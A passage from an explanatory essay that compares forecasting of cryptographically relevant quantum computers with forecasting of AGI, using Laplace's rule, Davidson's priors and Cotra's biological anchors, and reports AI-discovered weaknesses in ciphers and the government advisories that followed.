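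Exaggeration also did harm. Anyone who bought D-Wave shares at $30 had lost almost four fifths of their money by late November 2026. Researchers spent years looking for commercial uses of noisy machines, although the work taught them a great deal about controlling qubits. Experts who had learned to distrust announcements could miss the good ones, which may help explain the doubts about quantum advantage that Hangleiter found when he polled people in the field.

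## What does this history tell us about forecasting AGI?

People who doubt that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is near sometimes compare it to quantum computing, another technology that has seemed a decade away for decades. They are taking the outside view, which means forecasting a project from how similar projects turned out instead of from its own plans. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who developed the idea with Amos Tversky, often illustrated it with a school textbook he helped write. His team expected to finish in about two years. Kahneman then asked a colleague how long comparable teams had taken, and the colleague recalled that about 40% had never finished and the others had needed seven to ten years. Kahneman's team finished the book after eight years.

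Quantum computing is hard to use in a reference class, the set of similar projects that forecasters use for comparison, because nobody has yet built the machine that Shor's algorithm needs. We know that this project has taken more than 32 years so far, but not how long it will take in total.

Leaving out unfinished cases would make forecasts too optimistic. Suppose a reference class has three projects, two that took 10 and 20 years and one that is still going after 32. The two finished projects took 15 years on average. But all three have taken a total of 62 years and produced two successes, or one success per 31 years. If the chance of success is the same every year, 31 years is the better estimate of how long such a project takes.

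A forecast of AGI based on past technologies depends heavily on which ones are chosen. Quantum computing and nuclear fusion come to mind partly because they are famously unfinished. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, took six and a half years to get from the discovery of fission to the first test. The history of quantum computing alone can't show which of these technologies AGI resembles.

### Laplace's rule

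A forecaster without an agreed reference class can still estimate the chance of success from how long people have tried and failed. Laplace's rule of succession, from the 18th century, applies when every success rate seemed equally likely before the first trial. If n trials have all failed, the chance that the next one succeeds is 1/(n + 2).

Applying the rule to a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC), one able to break deployed public-key ciphers, means treating each year since 1994 as a failed trial. After 32 failures, the chance of another failure next year is 33/34. If that year also fails, the chance of failure the year after is 34/35, and so on up to 42/43 for the tenth year. Most terms cancel when these ten fractions are multiplied, leaving 33/43, or 77%, so the chance of a CRQC within ten years is 23%. After n failures, the chance of success within k years is k/(n +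 k + 1).

| Start of the wait | Years without success | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| CRQC, from Feynman's published talk (1982) | 44 | 18% |
| CRQC, from Shor's algorithm (1994) | 32 | 23% |
| CRQC, from superconducting gates at the error-correction threshold (2014) | 12 | 43% |
| AGI, from the Dartmouth workshop that named the field of AI (1956) | 70 | 12% |
| AGI, from the breakthrough of deep learning (2012) | 14 | 40% |

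In the latest Global Risk Institute survey, experts put the chance of a CRQC within ten years at 28–49%. The rule gives a number just below that range when counting from 1994 and inside it when counting from 2014. 2014 is arguably the better start date, because no superconducting gates were good enough for error correction before then. But a forecaster who picks the start date after seeing the experts' answer learns nothing from the rule.

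The rule also lowers the probability after every year without a machine. In 2004 it would have given a 48% chance of a CRQC within ten years, and in 2014 a 32% chance. Between 2014 and 2026, logical qubits began to outlast their physical qubits, and the estimated size of the machine fell about a thousandfold. Experts became more confident in the last few of those years, but the rule's probability kept falling because it depends only on the number of years without a machine.

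### Davidson's correction

Tom Davidson, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, studied this kind of reasoning in *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021). He objected that, before any failures, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten. These probabilities are far too high for AGI in 1956, although the organisers of that year's Dartmouth workshop hoped for a significant advance in one summer.

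That early optimism still distorts the results decades later. Suppose that in 1994 someone thought there was a 10% chance that a CRQC was physically impossible. Under Laplace's rule, if a CRQC were possible, there would be only a 1 in 33 chance that nobody had built one after 32 years. By this calculation, they should now be 79% sure that it is impossible, even though the hardware has improved enormously.

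Davidson solved this by deliberately choosing the probability for the first year, then lowering it with each failure. If that first-year probability is 1/N, the chance of success within k years after n failures is k/(N + n + k − 1). Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. To choose the first-year probability for AGI, he looked at several reference classes, including ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build and notable mathematical conjectures. He settled on 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300. The table applies his formula to the next ten years. His range was meant for AGI, so the CRQC columns are only for comparison.

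| Chance in the first year | CRQC, from 1982 | CRQC, from 1994 | AGI, from 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 18% | 23% | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 6.5% | 7.1% | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 2.8% | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.9% |

If the first-year probability is low, the start date hardly matters, because a few decades of failure add little to an N of several hundred. The forecast then depends almost entirely on N, which is a judgement about how hard the problem looked at the beginning.

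The estimate from Laplace's rule also depends on what counts as a trial. Davidson tried counting researchers' work and computing power instead of calendar years, and both raised his estimate because both were growing quickly. If research effort grows by 10% a year, the next ten years will contain 1.6 times as much as the previous 70 combined. Applying the rule to small units of effort would then raise the chance of AGI within ten years from 12% to 61%. Davidson's versions gave much lower numbers because they started from lower probabilities. Weighing these versions, he put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%.

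He deliberately left out how capable AI systems already were and how fast they were improving, so 8% was a starting point for a forecast, not his full opinion. He also used a demanding definition of AGI, as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and at no greater cost. The calculation no longer applies for someone who thinks today's chatbots are already AGI.

### Two forecasts of 2050

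Another approach is to estimate how much hardware the goal requires and when someone will have it. Two forecasts from 2020 did this and had almost the same median date. Sevilla and Riedel extrapolated the size and error rates of quantum computers, and their median date for breaking RSA-2048 was early 2050. In *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy extrapolated the computing power that a developer could afford for training one AI system. Her median date for AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did was about 2050.

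Cotra had no design for such an AI, so she used biology to estimate the computation needed to train one. She assumed that a human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A person reaches age 32 after about a billion seconds, so one estimate was 10²⁴ operations. Another, about 10⁴¹, covered all the computation that nervous systems performed over evolution. She gave weight to these and to several estimates in between, which were based on how much training neural networks seemed to need.

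Both forecasts underestimated how quickly researchers would reduce the requirement. Sevilla and Riedel kept it fixed, but the number of qubits that a machine on a flat grid would need to break RSA-2048 halved about every 15 months between 2012 and 2025, while Google's chips took five years to double their number of qubits. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. But Epoch AI, a research group that Sevilla went on to co-found, estimated in 2024 that for language models it halved about every eight months.

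Over ten years, halving every two and a half years reduces the requirement 16-fold, while halving every eight months reduces it about 33,000-fold. The computation used to train leading models has grown more than fourfold a year. At fourfold a year, it takes five and a half years to make up the roughly 2,000-fold difference.

Cotra had only one study of the speed of algorithmic progress to go on. It found a halving time of about 16 months for image recognition, and she chose a slower rate to be cautious. A less charitable explanation is that a model with so many adjustable inputs tends to produce whatever answer already seems respectable. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040, and said this was mostly because of further thought and conversation, not events. That fits the less charitable explanation, but it doesn't show that her original choices were unreasonable. The same suspicion applies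 to the survey of quantum experts, who give no model.

Gidney's design shows that 900,000 qubits are enough to break RSA-2048 if his assumptions about the hardware hold, so later work may lower that figure but should not raise it. Cotra's requirement, by contrast, was a guess that could be too high or too low. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, over ten times the estimate based on a human lifetime, yet few people called it AGI.

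Sevilla has said he wrote the quantum paper largely to find out whether such extrapolations work. He was "cautiously optimistic" that they do, mainly because sudden jumps in technology are rare. So far the trends in hardware have held up better than the assumptions about how much hardware is enough. That is a reason to extrapolate the amount of hardware required too, although algorithms may improve less steadily than machines.

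### What would count as AGI

A cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) is a good subject for forecasting because its owner can easily show that it works by factoring a number that nobody else can. A government, though, might keep such a machine secret.

AGI has no such test, though Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues proposed one in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. Based on research into human intelligence, they divide this into ten abilities, such as reading and writing, mathematics, and long-term memory, and each contributes up to 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories.

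This definition is precise enough for a forecast, but weighting the ten areas equally is a choice. A system that was perfect in nine areas but couldn't remember anything from one day to the next would score 90%. It might transform scientific research or be useless for a year-long job, and you couldn't tell which from the score. The "logical qubit" is a closer parallel to this problem than the CRQC. Companies counted logical qubits in different ways, and a few changed what a target meant before its date arrived. AI companies could do the same with AGI.

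The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts narrower events instead. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) unanimously predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a great deal. Before this update, even the earliest individual forecast gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

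Laplace's rule, counting from 1956, gives a 1.4% chance of AGI in 2027. To raise that to 50%, a forecaster needs evidence that is about 70 times more likely if AGI arrives in 2027 than if it doesn't. A forecaster who starts from Davidson's central value needs evidence that is about 370 times more likely.

There is strong evidence that AI is improving quickly. In 2020, leading models could do only software tasks that take a person a few seconds, and by the end of 2024 they could do tasks that take a person almost an hour. The AI Futures Project relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. Such evidence makes a wait of many decades for AGI much less likely. It is less useful for judging whether AGI will arrive in 2027 or in 2030, because AI would probably be improving quickly now in either case.

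Forecasts in the two fields have also erred in opposite directions. Laboratories achieved the main goals of the 2002 American quantum roadmap many years late, whereas Cotra's AI forecast now looks too slow. Assuming that technologists are generally too optimistic would have improved the first forecast but made the second worse.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Quantum engineers know what they have to build. By the threshold theorem, hardware with a low enough error rate can run a computation of any length, and Shor's algorithm is a known use for such hardware. Nobody has an equivalent theorem for AGI. AI researchers have scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's performance and the computation used to train it. These have held over a very wide range, but they don't show what level of performance amounts to AGI, or that a larger model will reach that level.

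The threshold theorem can't be used to predict how long it will take to make a hundred thousand good qubits, even though it might make quantum computing seem easier to forecast than AGI. It also means that a quantum computer has little commercial use until it crosses a demanding threshold, so companies have had to fund most of the work with money from investors, governments or other businesses.

AI is useful long before it reaches AGI. By early 2025 leading models were bringing in more than $10 billion a year, while venture capitalists put about $3.9 billion into quantum computing companies in all of 2025. Revenue pays for larger models, and hundreds of millions of users show developers where those models fail. The computation used to train leading models grows about a thousandfold in five years. On Sevilla and Riedel's scale, superconducting quantum computers improved about elevenfold between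 2019 and 2024. The two scales measure different things, but the gap roughly indicates how much more money and effort AI attracts.

AI funding collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, when the systems did not work as well as promised. For most of the years since 1956, AI looked more like quantum computing than it does now. This is the best argument for counting the wait for AGI from about 2012, although it means choosing the start date with hindsight.

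Laplace's rule also spreads the chance of success too evenly over the coming years. It gives a CRQC a 2.9% chance in 2027, but nobody can turn a machine with a hundred qubits into one with a hundred thousand in a year, so almost all of the chance lies later. For AGI, more of the chance may lie in the early years, because spending, chip production and electricity use can't keep growing at their present rates far beyond 2030. If AGI has not arrived before that growth slows, the chance per year could fall.

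AI can also speed up its own development, whereas a quantum computer doesn't help engineers build a better one until it is already very powerful. If AI takes over a growing share of AI research, progress should get faster, and past waiting times will become a poor guide to future ones. People disagree about how much faster, because new ideas still have to be tested on a limited supply of chips.

### The two forecasts are now linked

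AI is also speeding up research on quantum computers. Early examples are Li and colleagues' circuits for breaking RSA-2048 and the neural-network decoders for Willow and Helios.

A forecast for the CRQC therefore has to include a view about AI. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance of a CRQC by 2036 if humans do most of the research, and a 60% chance if AI soon outperforms them at research. Their overall forecast is 40% if they think such AI has a 50% chance of arriving soon, and 24% if they think it has a 10% chance. The experts' survey doesn't separate the two cases, so nobody can tell how much of its 28–49% estimate depends on AI.

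AI will probably improve quantum circuits and error-correcting codes faster than it can improve manufacturing and testing. Factories have to make the chips, lasers and refrigerators, and engineers need to find the rare faults that appear only when a large machine runs for days. Quantum computers look less likely to help AI for now. Sevilla doubts that they will matter much for AI, because the largest speed-ups are hard to achieve in practice and the smaller ones mostly disappear when ordinary computers split the work among many processors.

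### AI attacks the replacement ciphers

AI has affected the CRQC milestone most directly through mathematics. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported two attacks that its researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK has since left the standardisation process, according to Keyfactor, a company that sells encryption management. The other attack improved on earlier ones against AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data, but it covers only seven of the cipher's ten rounds and needs about 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so it does not threaten the full cipher.

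On November 30 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by its unreleased models, that exploits algebraic structure in the main replacement ciphers, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a key, and ML-DSA signs messages. Both rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Their designers chose lattices with this extra structure to save space and time, and cryptographers had assumed that it gave an attacker little help.

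The algorithm matters mainly for lattices much larger than the ones in use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of outside cryptographers, gives the algorithm's running time as n^(O(log n)), where n is the size of each structured part. This grows far more slowly than an exponential, but CIRG estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of the two standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Breaking RSA-2048 with Gidney's design takes about 2³³ Toffoli gates. The estimate for lattices is so high because the O in the formula allows for a multiplier in the exponent, which is large here. Without that multiplier, n^(log₂ n) would be 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴, since n is 256 in both standards.

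The standards' stronger versions also use more parts of size 256 rather than larger parts, so the new speed-up doesn't directly apply to them. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) advises people who already use these ciphers to do nothing for now, since a rushed change could introduce mistakes.

The result still left Anthropic "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind the two standards over the long run, Otto reports. CIRG expects the attack to improve, though perhaps not in ways that threaten the ciphers in use. It recommends continuing the move to the new standards, using their strongest versions where possible and combining ciphers that rest on different mathematics. More reassuringly, Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream lattice ciphers using ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the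 extra structure.

### The NSA's warning

Two days later, on December 2, the NSA and two other US agencies issued a more urgent warning in a joint statement. They said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. But the NSA separately told the operators of the most sensitive American networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. That night eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

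Some early coverage connected the warning with the lattice result. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre ruled out a connection the next day. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid and said it concerned different algorithms, which are already in use. He would not name them or say whether the attack needs a quantum computer.

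On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the discoveries were theirs. Each had found weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They did not name an algorithm and will not publish their methods. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) adds that both companies will switch their own systems by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned, so they evidently take the problem seriously.

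Outsiders have had to guess which ciphers are weak. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) infers from the NSA's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He thinks RSA might be safe enough as a temporary measure. But Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a confidential briefing, told people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Tsai (2026) reproduces his post in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

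Valsorda also argues that the attack runs on ordinary computers. A new quantum algorithm would pose little threat without a machine to run it, and the agencies did not mention any leap in quantum hardware. The argument is persuasive, but nobody who knows the details has confirmed it.

If he is right, AI may have done part of what people expected quantum computers to do to elliptic-curve cryptography. Until now, a forecast of the first CRQC was also a rough forecast of when today's public-key ciphers would fail. These are now separate questions, and what matters to anyone with secrets to protect is when the ciphers will fail. Whitehouse said that organisations could no longer excuse delay by arguing that quantum computers "may never turn up".

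Proving that a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) exists also becomes harder. Publishing the factors of an RSA-2048 number would show that someone had broken the cipher, but not that they had used a quantum computer, so examiners would now need to inspect the machine as well as check its answer.

The warning that quantum computers could break current ciphers may itself delay a machine able to do so. Once governments and companies have replaced those ciphers, a codebreaking machine will be useful mainly for reading messages recorded years earlier, and fewer people will want to pay for one. A forecast based only on hardware and algorithms would leave out this drop in demand.
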